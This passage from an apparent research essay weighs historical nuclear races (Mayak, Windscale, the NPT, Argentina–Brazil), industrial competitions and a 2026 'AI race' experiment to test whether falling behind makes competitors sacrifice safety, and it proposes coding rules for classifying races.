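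A member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and let inspectors check it. For two decades the inspectors mainly confirmed that declared material was still where it should be. After the 1991 Gulf War, investigators found that Iraq, a treaty member, had a complete bomb design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, more than the 25 kilograms the IAEA counts as enough for a bomb. The uranium was mostly imported reactor fuel that the inspectors already knew about, but they had missed the secret programme in which Iraq planned to use it.

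The IAEA then began looking for undeclared sites as well, and in 1997 it approved an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. The agency still largely missed a Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. Even so, no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an analysis published by CSIS, a Washington research institute.

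### How Argentina and Brazil stepped back

Emery-Xu and colleagues name two countries, Argentina and Brazil, as able to build a bomb but unwilling to risk a race. Both backed away from building one before they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. Until then, each was the other's main rival.

Argentina and Brazil treated each other as a major threat in their military doctrines, and their armed forces had plans for a war, according to Americas Quarterly (2015). They also competed for prestige through their nuclear programmes. But *Rethinking Nuclear Cooperation in Argentina's and Brazil's Competition for Prestige, 1972–1980* describes increasing cooperation between their technical experts in the late 1970s. In 1980, their military presidents signed a nuclear cooperation agreement.

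The Wilson Center's *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* identifies three crises that could have started a race between Argentina and Brazil. The first was a dispute over the Itaipu dam. The second was Argentina's announcement in 1983 that it could enrich uranium. The third came in 1986, when Brazilian newspapers revealed deep shafts at an air force base at Cachimbo that looked suitable for a nuclear test. By then both countries had civilian presidents, Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney, who got on well. They had declared in 1985 that their programmes were peaceful, and in 1987 and 1988 they toured each other's enrichment plants.

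In 1991 Brazil and Argentina founded a joint inspection agency, ABACC. Each country's inspectors check the other's sites, and the IAEA inspects both. Physics Today's *ABACC to the future* credits the agency with creating the trust both countries needed to live without nuclear weapons.

Brazil and Argentina may not have given up much. *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina* (Spektor, 2015) finds that some Brazilian officers wanted Brazil to have a bomb one day but never won political support. The navy, which gained control of most of the programme, argued against weapons and wanted reactors for submarines.

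This case provides little evidence about large gaps because the two rivals were fairly close. They grew calmer as they learned more about each other, which is the opposite of the prediction in the table for a small public gap. The result is consistent with the models if enmity was low, as it probably was after 1985.

### Does the treaty itself restrain anyone?

The raw record can't show whether the treaty restrains countries, because countries choose whether to join. A government that never wanted nuclear weapons gives up nothing by signing and gets help with its reactors. All the countries that joined might therefore have held back even without the treaty.

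Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to deal with this problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). Of the 13 earlier statistical studies they counted, six found less proliferation among treaty members and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Their own data record whether each country pursued nuclear weapons in a given year. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty, given its circumstances, and paired members with very similar non-members. In the matched sample, they estimated the annual probability of pursuing a weapon at 6.65 percent for non-members and 1.14 percent for members.

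Self-selection could produce the same figures. Suppose that ambitious governments pursue a bomb in 10 percent of years, whether or not they have joined the treaty, and that other governments never do. If 66.5 percent of non-members and 11.4 percent of members were ambitious, the two rates would be 6.65 and 1.14 percent, even though the treaty had no effect. Matching makes this explanation less likely, since it compares countries with similar visible reasons to want a bomb. But it can't account for hidden ambitions, and governments that want a bomb have good reason to hide it.

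There is related evidence of such sorting in the ratification of regional treaties that ban nuclear weapons. In *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, Fuhrmann and Li studied the 109 countries eligible to join these treaties and found that those with nuclear resources or a history of military conflict were less likely to ratify.

CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* nevertheless calls the 2016 study the most credible statistical answer so far. Hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse its result. The CSIS analysis also points out that nuclear programmes have been few and mostly secret, and that recoding a handful of them can change a study's findings. The treaty probably restrains some governments, but the sixfold figure is too uncertain to measure how much.

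The study compares members with non-members. It does not test whether either group held back because it knew it was far behind, which also limits its use for the table of four cases.

### Other reasons to hold back

A state can rely on an ally's protection instead of building its own bomb. West Germany, Japan and South Korea all had the industry to build one, or soon would, and all relied on American forces. In *Article Review Forum 68*, introduced by Maddux (2017), Hal Brands reviews work by the historian Francis Gavin and agrees that such guarantees helped limit proliferation. But he wonders how much of the effect came from the promise of protection and how much from the American troops stationed in those countries.

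Countries that protected their allies often also pressured them not to build nuclear weapons. In the mid-1970s the United States pushed South Korea to give up a French plant that could have produced plutonium. Bell and colleagues (2023) argue that American sanctions policies deterred some countries from starting nuclear programmes, and that the United States also used its influence over civilian nuclear industries. Successful threats are hard to count because a country that expects sanctions may never begin the programme that would trigger them.

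Many governments, such as Brazil's, may not have wanted a bomb. Others may have wanted one only if their neighbours were getting one. Kaplow's *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022) finds that members of the nonproliferation regime are more likely to comply as time passes with few violations, and more likely to cheat when they see others cheating. Japan's debates about nuclear weapons fit this pattern. A government that waits for its neighbours is watching the gap between itself and them, not the gap in the table. Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* treats proliferation as many local rivalries, which the superpowers manage with threats and bribes.

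The last explanation is that the great powers acted together. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers had to cooperate to force unwilling countries to comply, and that this was feasible only because most countries complied willingly in return for the treaty's benefits. Each superpower had found an ally harder to manage once it had nuclear weapons, as the United States did with France and the Soviet Union did with China. Their evidence comes from the history of the negotiations and data on how the superpowers reacted when countries refused to join or broke the rules. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the system has substantially reduced proliferation.

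Leopoldo Nuti, another reviewer in the forum, thinks the theory gives too little weight to the Soviet fear of a West German bomb. The theory also does not easily explain the treaty's success after the Cold War, when France, China, Argentina and Brazil all joined. If the theory is right, however, restraint should weaken as relations among the great powers worsen. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, published in January 2026, warns that competition among the United States, China and Russia is already eroding the system.

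In most of these accounts, a large gap matters because stronger countries can punish or protect weaker ones. In the race models, it matters because the laggard decides that it can't win.

### Are the stockpiles public?

The treaty is in the table's public-information row partly because Emery-Xu and colleagues say that most nuclear powers' stockpiles are public. Official figures don't support this claim.

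| State | Official information about its stockpile |
|---|---|
| United States | 3,748 warheads in September 2023, published in July 2024 |
| Britain | A ceiling of 260, announced in 2021, when it stopped publishing the number in service |
| France | Fewer than 300, according to its president in 2020 |
| Russia | No total; in 2023 it suspended its reports on deployed long-range weapons, and the treaty requiring them expired in February 2026 |
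| China, India, Pakistan, North Korea | No total |
| Israel | Does not confirm that it has nuclear weapons |

Only three of the nine nuclear-armed states have published a total or a ceiling for their warhead stockpiles. SIPRI estimates that in January 2025 those three held about 4,200 of the roughly 9,600 warheads in military stockpiles, which is less than half. The public knows about the other six stockpiles mainly through outside researchers.

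The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't require nuclear powers to reveal their weapons. Its inspections cover members without nuclear weapons, so it mainly provides information about the states that are behind. This may not matter much for the prediction that states hold back when they know they are far behind, since a country with no bombs can tell that it is far behind Russia without knowing whether Russia has 4,000 warheads or 5,000. The information is therefore public enough for the table, but not because of the treaty.

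### The Soviet crash programme

In August 1945 the American lead in atomic weapons was very public. The United States had destroyed two cities with atomic bombs, and within days it published a general account of how it had made them. The Soviet Union had only a small project, started during the war. On 20 August Stalin's government set up a special committee under Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, with almost unlimited powers to get a bomb quickly. Hundreds of thousands of people eventually worked on the programme, many of them prisoners.

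The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) explains that Soviet scientists had ideas for a lighter and more powerful design but copied the American one because they knew it worked. Espionage therefore made the Soviet Union more cautious in its choice of design, but it also gave Soviet leaders good reason to believe they could catch up.

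The Soviets were far less cautious about producing the plutonium. The production complex later known as Mayak, in the southern Urals, started its first reactor in June 1948. By early 1949, so many of its aluminium tubes were corroding and leaking that the engineers had to shut it down. The Soviet Union had no spare load of uranium, and discarding the fuel would have delayed the bomb, so workers removed tens of thousands of radioactive uranium blocks and sorted them by hand to reuse the sound ones. According to records published after the Cold War, the reactor's workers received an average dose of about 0.94 sieverts in 1949, roughly three times the plant's own limit and nearly 50 times the maximum annual average of 0.02 sieverts that international guidelines now recommend.

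From 1949 to 1956 the complex also poured radioactive waste into the Techa, a small river that villages downstream used for drinking water. About 28,000 people lived along its banks. Most of the radioactivity entered the river between March 1950 and November 1951, and the authorities began moving villagers away only later. In September 1957 a waste tank's cooling failed and the tank exploded, contaminating a large area and forcing more than 10,000 people from their homes.

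The decision to save the uranium is good evidence that a lagging state gave up safety for speed, because the alternative was a known delay. The river dumping and the tank explosion are weaker evidence, because most of the dumping came after the first Soviet test and the explosion came eight years after it, although the Soviet Union was still trying to catch up with the larger American stockpile. A government that used prisoners as labour might also have neglected safety without a race. The United States had no close rival by 1945, but its plutonium plant at Hanford released large amounts of radioactive iodine in its early years, though its workers received much lower doses than Soviet workers did.

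The Soviet Union showed very little of the restraint that the table predicts. The equations behind the table fit the Soviet case better, because they allow a state that is far behind to be reckless when enmity is high. But the models don't explain why the Soviet Union was racing at all when the United States had already won.

### Britain's hydrogen bomb and the Windscale fire

Britain was also far behind the leader, the United States, which was its closest ally. Britain had helped to build the first American bombs, but in 1946 Congress cut off most nuclear cooperation. The British government decided in 1947 to build its own atomic bomb and tested it in 1952. In July 1954 it decided to build a hydrogen bomb. It wanted to finish before an international ban on testing could stop it, and it hoped success would persuade the Americans to share their designs again.

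The work depended on two reactors at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England. Each was a large block of graphite with uranium fuel in horizontal channels, and fans blew air through it and up a chimney to cool it. Neutrons from the fuel knock carbon atoms in the graphite out of place, which stores energy. If that energy comes out suddenly, it can overheat the fuel, so the operators heated the graphite from time to time to release the energy gradually, a process called annealing.

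The demands of the weapons programme reduced the margin for error in several ways:

- The hydrogen bomb programme needed tritium, a form of hydrogen, so the operators put cartridges of lithium and magnesium into reactors designed to make plutonium. Magnesium burns easily, and a later version of the cartridge held more of the metal behind less protective aluminium.
- Lithium absorbs neutrons, so they added slightly enriched uranium to keep the reaction going, which put more strain on the fuel.
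- They also let more time pass between anneals. This kept the reactors producing for longer but allowed more energy to build up.

The operators began to anneal the first reactor on 7 October 1957. Temperatures seemed to be falling too soon, so the next day they heated it again. Their instruments were in the right places for normal running but not for finding the hottest spots during an anneal. On 10 October they discovered that the fuel was on fire. Carbon dioxide didn't put it out. The next morning they pumped in water, despite the risk of an explosion, and the fire died down once they also shut off the air. Filters at the top of the chimney caught part of the radioactivity. The government had milk from about 500 square kilometres of farmland thrown away, and one later estimate was that the fire would eventually cause about 240 cancers.

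The official inquiry blamed the second heating, while some later investigators suspected that one of the new cartridges caught fire first. In *Windscale 1957* (1992), the historian Lorna Arnold describes an organisation with too few experienced staff and too many military orders. Hurry can't fully explain the fire, since the designers had not understood the stored energy when they chose air-cooled graphite in the 1940s. But the cartridges and the longer intervals were chosen to increase or protect production, so the fire is among the clearest historical cases of a state that was behind in a race giving up safety for speed and putting bystanders at risk.

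Britain tested a true hydrogen bomb four weeks after the fire. Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, withheld the inquiry's full report, partly because he feared it would damage talks with the United States about sharing weapons designs. The United States agreed to share them in July 1958.

### North Korea

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. Inspectors later caught it doing undeclared work with plutonium, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave. Ford recounts in *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal* that North Korea suspended its withdrawal that June, just before it would have taken effect. American officials confronted it in 2002 with evidence of secret uranium enrichment, and it left the treaty in January 2003. It tested a bomb in October 2006.

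The inspections exposed the cheating, but that was not enough. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* points out that neither the treaty nor the IAEA has the power to enforce the rules. Other states had to enforce them, and North Korea was already so isolated that sanctions threatened it less than they would have threatened Brazil.

Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute North Korea's behaviour to its high enmity. The country had also lost much of its outside support, since the Soviet Union recognised South Korea in 1990 and then collapsed, and China recognised South Korea in 1992. North Korea had no prospect of matching the American arsenal, but a few bombs that might survive an attack could be enough to make the United States hesitate to start a war.

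### What separates the two groups

The following table compares the cases on four possible explanations. The entries are rough judgements based on the histories above.

| Laggard | Hostile to a stronger state? | Could it hope to catch up? | Did an ally protect it? | Would a small arsenal help it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Built a bomb |
| Britain, 1946–57 | Yes, to the Soviet Union | No | Yes | Yes | Built a bomb |
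| North Korea, 1993–2006 | Yes | No | Weakly | Yes | Built a bomb |
| West Germany and Japan | Yes, to the Soviet Union | No | Yes | Doubtful | Held back |
| Argentina and Brazil | Mildly, to each other | Yes, with each other | No | Doubtful | Held back |

Hostility alone doesn't explain why some states held back and others went ahead, because West Germany feared the Soviet Union at least as much as Britain did. The hope of catching up doesn't explain it either, since Britain and North Korea had none. An ally's protection helps explain why West Germany and Japan held back, but Britain had the same ally and went ahead.

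How much each state stood to gain from a small arsenal could explain all five cases in the table. For the Soviet Union, even a few bombs would begin to end the American monopoly. Britain wanted both influence in Washington and some independence from it. Mark Bell, whose work the 2017 forum also reviews, argues that the bomb did make Britain more independent, although Brands notes that Bell lacks evidence that it changed policy in particular cases. But a West German bomb might have provoked the Soviet Union and driven away the Americans. This explanation benefits from hindsight, since it is easy to assume that a bomb was valuable to any government that built one. It would be more convincing if historians could show from records of the time that governments that held back had expected little benefit.

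If it is right, it undermines an assumption behind the race models. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the loser never gets anything from its own technology. Even when the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster, only the winner collects the prize. Suppose instead that a laggard has a chance *p* of finishing first and a chance *q* of finishing at all, and that finishing second is worth *v*, where finishing first is worth 1. Leaving aside the risk of disaster, its programme is then worth

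$$p + (q-p)v$$

After August 1945, *p* was zero for the Soviet Union. If only first place counted, *v* was zero too and the programme was worthless. If *q* was 0.9 and *v* was 0.5, the programme was worth 0.45, which could easily justify a high cost. Stafford and Trager similarly observe that almost having a nuclear weapon is worth little, but that a state that can already destroy its enemy gains little from being able to do it twice. The second country to gain the ability to destroy its enemy may benefit nearly as much as the first.

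The value of second place, *v*, explains why a laggard enters a race but not why it hurries. If *v* stayed the same for decades, a laggard that had already lost could build its bomb slowly and safely. But the Soviet Union and Britain both saw reasons to hurry. Soviet leaders wanted to shorten the American monopoly on the bomb, and the British expected a test ban to end their chance. This time pressure probably reduced safety at Mayak and Windscale more than the size of the gap did. It is hard to say whether North Korea also sacrificed safety for speed, because outsiders know little about how carefully it built its bombs.

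## What do industrial races and experiments show?

Each of the arms races described so far happened once, between rivals that differed in many ways, so we can't test whether a smaller American lead would have made reactor workers in the Soviet bomb programme safer. Industrial races and experiments provide many more observations. Economists have followed ten drug firms for about two decades and compared more than 20,000 protein structures, and in 2026 researchers reported how hundreds of people chose between safe and unsafe development for small sums of money.

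The table sorts these competitions by the same criteria used for states, which are what the rivals could see of each other's capability and how large the real gap was. It also includes the British naval scare of 1909 because, although the rivals were governments, the scare was about the capacity of shipyards and gun factories.

| Competition | Information | Real capability gap | Outcome recorded |
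|---|---|---|---|
| British and German battleships, 1909 | Private | Fairly large, in Britain's favour | Ships ordered |
| Disk drives | Public once a drive is on sale | Varies between firms | Innovation |
| Drug discovery | Mostly private | Varies, and rivals can rarely see it | Spending and patents |
| Protein structures | Private | Varies, and rivals cannot see it | Time taken and quality |
| Laboratory race, 2026 | Public | None at first, then changes each round | Unsafe choices |

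### The naval scare of 1909

In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which made every older battleship obsolete, and Germany soon began building ships of the same kind. German law set how many it would start each year, so the plan was public, but the speed of construction was not. Late in 1908 the British learned that Germany had promised shipyards contracts for two battleships before the German parliament had voted the money. They also knew that Krupp, the main German gun maker, had enlarged its works. Guns and their mountings often delayed a battleship's completion, so the Admiralty concluded that Germany could now build as fast as Britain.

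Arthur Marder's *From the Dreadnought to Scapa Flow* (1961) gives the standard account. The Admiralty warned that Germany might have 17 of the new battleships and battlecruisers by the spring of 1912, or 21 if its yards worked at full capacity. The German government replied that it would have 13, and not before late 1912. British ministers had no way to check this, and many did not believe it.

The Admiralty had asked for six ships that year, and some ministers wanted four. The cabinet settled on four at once and four more if they proved necessary. The Conservative opposition campaigned for all eight, and in July the government agreed, citing new Italian and Austrian plans as well.

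At the end of March 1912, Germany had nine of these ships in service, about half the Admiralty's main forecast. It reached 13 that October, as it had said it would. Britain had 15 in March and would have had almost as many without the four extra ships.

The scare resembles the missile gap in several ways, including that some people gained from the alarm. H. H. Mulliner, who ran a British gun works that was short of orders, had been warning the government about Krupp since 1906. But the Admiralty had better evidence than the American analysts of 1957, because the early contracts and Krupp's expansion were real. It misjudged how many finished ships would result.

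This episode supports the view that hiding capability can alarm a rival, and it shows that honest disclosure does little good if the rival can't verify it. It is poor evidence for the table of four cases, which concerns the laggard's risk, because Britain was the leader. The race was also mostly to build more ships of an existing type, and there is no sign that the hurry made the ships unsafe. Three British battlecruisers blew up at the Battle of Jutland in 1916, partly because of how their crews handled ammunition, but none belonged to the 1909 programme.

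### Do firms work harder when they are behind?

Patent-race models give conflicting predictions about how hard the leader will work. In the model by Harris and Vickers, the leader works harder than the follower. In work by the economist Jennifer Reinganum, an established leader can have less reason to innovate, because its new product would partly replace one it already sells.

Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, tested whether a computer disk drive maker's position relative to its rivals affected its decision to innovate. Rivals could buy and measure each other's drives, so they knew roughly where they stood, though not what the others would release next. After controlling for technological opportunity, shortages of finance, and firms entering or leaving the industry, Lerner found that firms trailing the leader innovated more, as Reinganum's work predicts.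 The effect was weaker among firms that made drives for their own use and when there were many new entrants. In both cases a firm has less reason to watch any one rival, which makes it more likely that rivalry explains the pattern.

The same pattern appears in the drives' storage density. The firm that led in one year was less likely than those just behind it to innovate in the next. Laggards also survived longer than a winner-take-all race would suggest.

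However, a leader may be slow for reasons unrelated to feeling safe. Mitsuru Igami studied why established disk-drive makers innovated later than new ones between 1981 and 1998, despite having lower costs and good reason to move first. He attributes at least 51 percent of the delay to *cannibalisation*, in which a firm's new product takes sales from its older ones. A state building its first nuclear weapon has no older version to protect, so this part of the result may not apply to arms races.

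Competition between drug companies has been the textbook example of a patent race. *Racing To Invest?* (Cockburn and Henderson, 1994) tested whether the companies behave as if they are in one, using confidential records from ten large firms over more than 17 years. According to Cockburn's later account in OHE's *Risk and Return* (1999), five of the firms were American and five European, and together they did about a quarter of the world's drug research. The records showed spending on narrow programmes, such as one class of blood-pressure drugs, so the economists could compare firms working on the same problem.

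Cockburn and Henderson first had to account for firms responding to the same discovery rather than to each other. If a university discovers a promising enzyme, for example, ten firms may all start work on it independently. They identified such discoveries partly by tracking the 100 most cited life sciences papers each year. After allowing for these shared opportunities, they found almost no link between a firm's spending and its rivals' spending. Changes in spending weren't linked either. By far the best predictor of a firm's spending on a programme was its spending on that programme the year before.

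The researchers also looked for signs that each firm's discoveries left fewer for its rivals. A drug firm whose rivals were 10 percent more productive than average was itself about 2 percent more productive, measured in important patents per dollar of research. The firms seemed to be learning from each other's successes.

OHE's chapter gives some reasons for caution. Ten firms is a small sample, and the study covered drug discovery but not testing in patients, where firms may behave differently. Weak links between firms' spending are also compatible with a race in which one firm gets so far ahead that its rivals give up and their spending stops following the leader's.

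Another possible explanation is secrecy, since a firm can't match a rival's budget if it can't see it. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a competitor responds only to its own capability when capabilities are private, so the model roughly predicts the lack of reaction. The drug study therefore provides little evidence of what the firms would have done if their budgets had been public. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Drug trials* (2023) describes more recent research suggesting that firms do watch their rivals' early investments and tests closely, but that only a successful demonstration in patients really matters.

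Laboratory games can make progress visible and hold other conditions constant. In *Racing with uncertainty* (2002), Daniel Zizzo tested the Harris and Vickers model with a race of several steps, in which investing more raised a player's chance of advancing. The results gave the model only limited support. In *Understanding perpetual R&D races* (2010), Yves Breitmoser, Jonathan Tan and Zizzo studied races with a series of prizes and no fixed end. Players invested most when they were close together, and in most versions of the game one player ended up with a lasting lead.

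Philippe Aghion and three colleagues varied the strength of competition in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (2018) by changing how much profit two firms could make while they were level. When level firms earned less, they invested more in getting ahead, while firms that were already behind invested less, especially if little time remained.

These games support the idea that close, visible rivals try harder and that some laggards become discouraged. Their results for followers differ from the disk-drive results, perhaps because the players had no old products to protect. None of the games let players gain speed by being careless, so they can't show whether the extra effort reduced safety.

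### Haste and quality in protein research

A study of structural biologists is more relevant to safety because it measures the quality of the racers' work. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They grow a crystal of the protein, record how it scatters X-rays, and fit a model of the molecule to the results. The first team to publish gets most of the credit, and teams usually hide their progress. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) examined 20,434 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where journals have required scientists to deposit their results since the late 1990s. The study included only the first structure of each protein because teams compete to publish first.

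They could not directly observe how much competition a team expected, so they estimated each protein's *potential*, meaning how heavily other scientists would cite its structure. They based the estimate on facts known before the work began, such as the organism the protein came from and the number of earlier papers about it. As expected, proteins with more potential attracted more competition. Structures at the 90th percentile of potential were 4 percentage points, or about 60 percent, more likely than those at the 10th to involve two teams finishing at about the same time.

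To measure haste, Hill and Stein used the time between the X-ray experiment and the deposit of the finished structure. For quality they combined three technical scores:

- the fineness of detail in the X-ray data;
- how well the model predicted a portion of the data that the scientists had set aside;
- the share of the molecule's building blocks joined at implausible angles.

The archive calculates or checks these scores itself, so a team can't improve them by exaggerating.

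Teams finished the high-potential structures more than two months faster, and the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. (A standard deviation is a measure of how much a score typically varies. A drop of 0.7 would take an average structure to about the 24th percentile if the scores followed a bell curve.)

Important proteins might have worse structures because they are harder to work out, but allowing for the size of the molecule hardly changed Hill and Stein's result. In a draft of the article, Hill and Stein (2024) also found that human proteins, which attract more competition, were slightly simpler than others but had structures more than 0.2 standard deviations worse. The best comparison is with publicly funded groups tasked with covering as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups published only about 20 percent of their structures in journals, compared with more than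 80 percent for other scientists, so they had less reason to race. The quality of their structures fell less steeply as a protein's potential rose than it did for other scientists.

The evidence for lower quality is stronger than the evidence for haste. When Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist, the drop in quality was still about three-quarters as large, but the difference in speed was no longer statistically clear. Their measure of time leaves out the slow work of growing the crystal, so it may miss much of the haste.

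They also ran a survey experiment with researchers from several fields and randomly varied how competitive a project appeared to be. Researchers who believed that competition was strong worked faster and did fewer quality checks. This result is especially relevant to information gaps because the experiment varied only what researchers believed about their rivals. But survey answers may differ from what people do in their own laboratories.

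An experiment by Leonid Tiokhin and Maxime Derex, *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game* (2019), had a similar result. Its players could gather more evidence before guessing the answer to a problem. When they had to compete to answer first, they guessed on less evidence and were wrong more often.

In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), Hill and Stein found that teams that lost a protein race got 21 percent fewer citations and were less likely to publish in a top journal, which is a setback but not a disaster for a career. If scientists do worse work to avoid a loss of that size, governments might sacrifice much more quality to avoid military defeat. But governments also face much worse consequences if they get the work wrong.

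The results fit the private-information case in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where a team with a given level of capability chooses less safety when it has more rivals. They don't show whether openness would help, because the teams were secretive under both strong and weak competition.

The damage was also largely reversible. Later teams improved most of the poor structures, usually by doing a new experiment, and Hill and Stein estimate that these improvements have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. Repeating an experiment can't undo a reactor accident, however. For safety risks, the study is good evidence that competition can reduce care that outsiders can't easily see. It doesn't show how often less careful work would lead to an accident, since a structure can be 0.7 standard deviations worse than another and still be usable.

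### An experiment with unsafe choices

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited participants online and analysed the choices of 338 people in 172 pairs. Each person played a company in a technology race. In every round, a safe choice moved the company forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved it 1.5 steps and paid more in that round, whatever the rival chose. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The company in front at the end won 100 units of game money, worth £2, and a tie split the prize.

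A winner that had made unsafe choices could lose everything it had earned. The chance of this loss was the share of rounds in which it had chosen unsafely, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Players could always see each other's previous choice, earnings, risk and position, so information in this race was public.

The rules make a small amount of carelessness very tempting. In a race of nine rounds with a maximum risk of 60 percent, two players who always choose safely tie and earn 59 units each. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, she wins the whole prize at a risk of about 7 percent and can expect about 103 units. Decisiveness, as defined earlier, is extremely high because a lead of half a step is enough to win. If both players always choose unsafely and the maximum risk is 90 percent, each can expect only about 7 units.

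Players chose unsafely in 64 percent of later rounds when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and in 56 percent of them at both 60 and 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before the experiment that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but players were no more careful. The higher rate at 10 percent may partly reflect who took part, because the researchers added that version later with a noticeably different group. About 69 percent of that group were South African, compared with 23 percent of those who faced a 60 percent risk. A separate test of each person's willingness to gamble did not predict their choices in the race.

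The rival's behaviour mattered more. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had made one, enough to raise a 45 percent chance to about 66 percent. Part of this difference may exist only because some pairs were more reckless throughout. In an analysis that allows for such differences between pairs, the effect is much smaller and not quite statistically significant by the usual standard.

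The evidence about race position is weaker than the title implies. In the most detailed analysis, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but only when both players had chosen safely in the previous round. After a player's own unsafe choice, a lead was estimated to raise the odds by nearly a fifth. Unsafe choices also create leads, so reckless players tend to be in front, which makes it hard to separate the effect of position from the players' own recklessness. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they describe the analysis as exploratory.

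The rules may also explain why some laggards were reckless. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, so someone too far behind to catch up could choose unsafely at no risk and collect a little more money each round. Such a player might look desperate to recover but have already given up on winning. The experiment also can't properly test the prediction that a distant laggard will hold back, because holding back cost that player money and protected nobody.

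*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* is also limited by its small stakes. Participants received £2 for taking part and a bonus of at most £5, and a setback hurt only the person who had taken the risk. People may gamble more freely with a small prize than a government would with its citizens' lives. They might also be more careful if their choices could harm a stranger, or less careful if someone else would bear most of the harm. The experiment can't show which of these effects would occur.

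### Effort, quality and danger

The best-supported prediction is that competition makes people less careful when they can't see their rivals' progress. The protein data support it on a large scale, and the survey experiment suggests that believing there is competition is enough to make people less careful. The prediction that close rivals who can see each other try harder has fair support, although the disk-drive leaders were less eager than the firms behind them. There is only tentative support for the claim that laggards take more risks when they can see the gap, because it comes from one experiment whose rules encouraged risk-taking.

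The central claim of the table of four cases is that publicity makes a close laggard more reckless and a distant one less reckless, but this remains untested. A test would have to give some players a head start, hide the rival's progress from half of the pairs, and make a disaster harm both players. None of the studies here did all three, and the industrial ones compare firms or scientists without varying what they know about their rivals.

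Much of the apparent disagreement between these studies comes from treating effort, quality and danger as the same outcome. A drug firm that doubles its research budget is making more effort, but it may spend some of the money on better tests. A biologist who publishes a low-resolution structure has done lower-quality work, but nobody is hurt and another team can improve it. Work becomes dangerous only when poor quality can cause serious harm before anyone corrects it. A study of spending can therefore show that a race is intense without showing that it is unsafe. Even a race with modest spending can be dangerous if the few people in it skip important safety checks.

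## How reliably can a race be classified, and where does AI fall?

No experiment has yet tested the table of four cases, so its support comes from the cases themselves. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose one case for each cell, and they give no rule for deciding when a gap is large or a risk is high.

Choosing examples this way can make a theory look well supported even if it predicts no better than chance. Suppose each race has an even chance of matching the theory's prediction. Four races picked at random would all match about 6 percent of the time. But if a theorist can choose from three races for each cell, the chance that at least one of the three matches is seven in eight, and the chance of filling all four cells is $(7/8)^4$, or about 59 percent. There is no sign that Emery-Xu and colleagues searched for examples this way, but readers can't tell how many other races would have fitted.

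### Three problems with the table

The missile race and the space race began with the same rocket, the R-7, which was the first Soviet intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik in October 1957. The table lists the missile race under private information and the space race under public information, although Sputnik showed everyone that the rocket worked. One could defend the missile race's label by arguing that the Soviets hid only the number of missiles, but the label would then depend on whether the coder looks at that number or at the rocket's power.

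South Africa's gap was also large, whether its rivals were the two superpowers or its neighbours. The country was more than thirty years behind the superpowers, and its neighbours had no weapons programmes. The case therefore belongs with the large gaps, where the table predicts high risk under private information, and it would count against the theory.

The ratings also describe different outcomes, none of which measures the chance of a disaster. "High" means a missile build-up in one case and a hurried satellite launch in the other, while "low" means that states stayed out of the race.

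### Rules that someone else could apply

The following rules code one competitor's decisions at a time, because the two sides of a race often saw different things.

- Information is public if the competitor could check its rival's capability without relying on the rival's word, and private if it could not.
- The real gap is how long the side that was behind took to match the leader, or would probably have taken. Up to two years counts as "just" ahead or behind, and anything longer as "far".
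- The believed gap uses the same scale, but reflects what the competitor's own officials thought at the time.
- Hostility is high if the competitor feared that the other side would use its success against it.
- For entry risk, a competitor "sped up" if it started, enlarged or hurried a programme at least partly in response to another state. It "held back" if it stayed out or cut back.
- Disaster risk is high if the competitor gave up a particular safeguard to save time or keep up production. It is low if the competitor accepted a delay or an expense to keep one.

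The table below applies these rules to the historical cases. A question mark means the entry is doubtful, and a dash means that there is no clear evidence or that the rule does not apply. The industrial studies are not in the table because each covers many competitions.

| Competitor and programme | Information | Real position | Believed position | Hostility | Entry | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
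| Britain, ironclads, 1861 | Public? | Just behind | Just behind | High? | Sped up | – |
| Britain, battleships, 1909 | Private | Just ahead? | Level? | High | Sped up | – |
| Germany, atomic bomb, 1942 | Private | Just ahead? | Far ahead | High | Held back | – |
| United States, atomic bomb, from late 1942 | Private | Far ahead | Just behind? | High | Sped up | Low? |
| United States, radioactive poisons, 1943 | Private | Far ahead? | Just behind? | High | Sped up | – |
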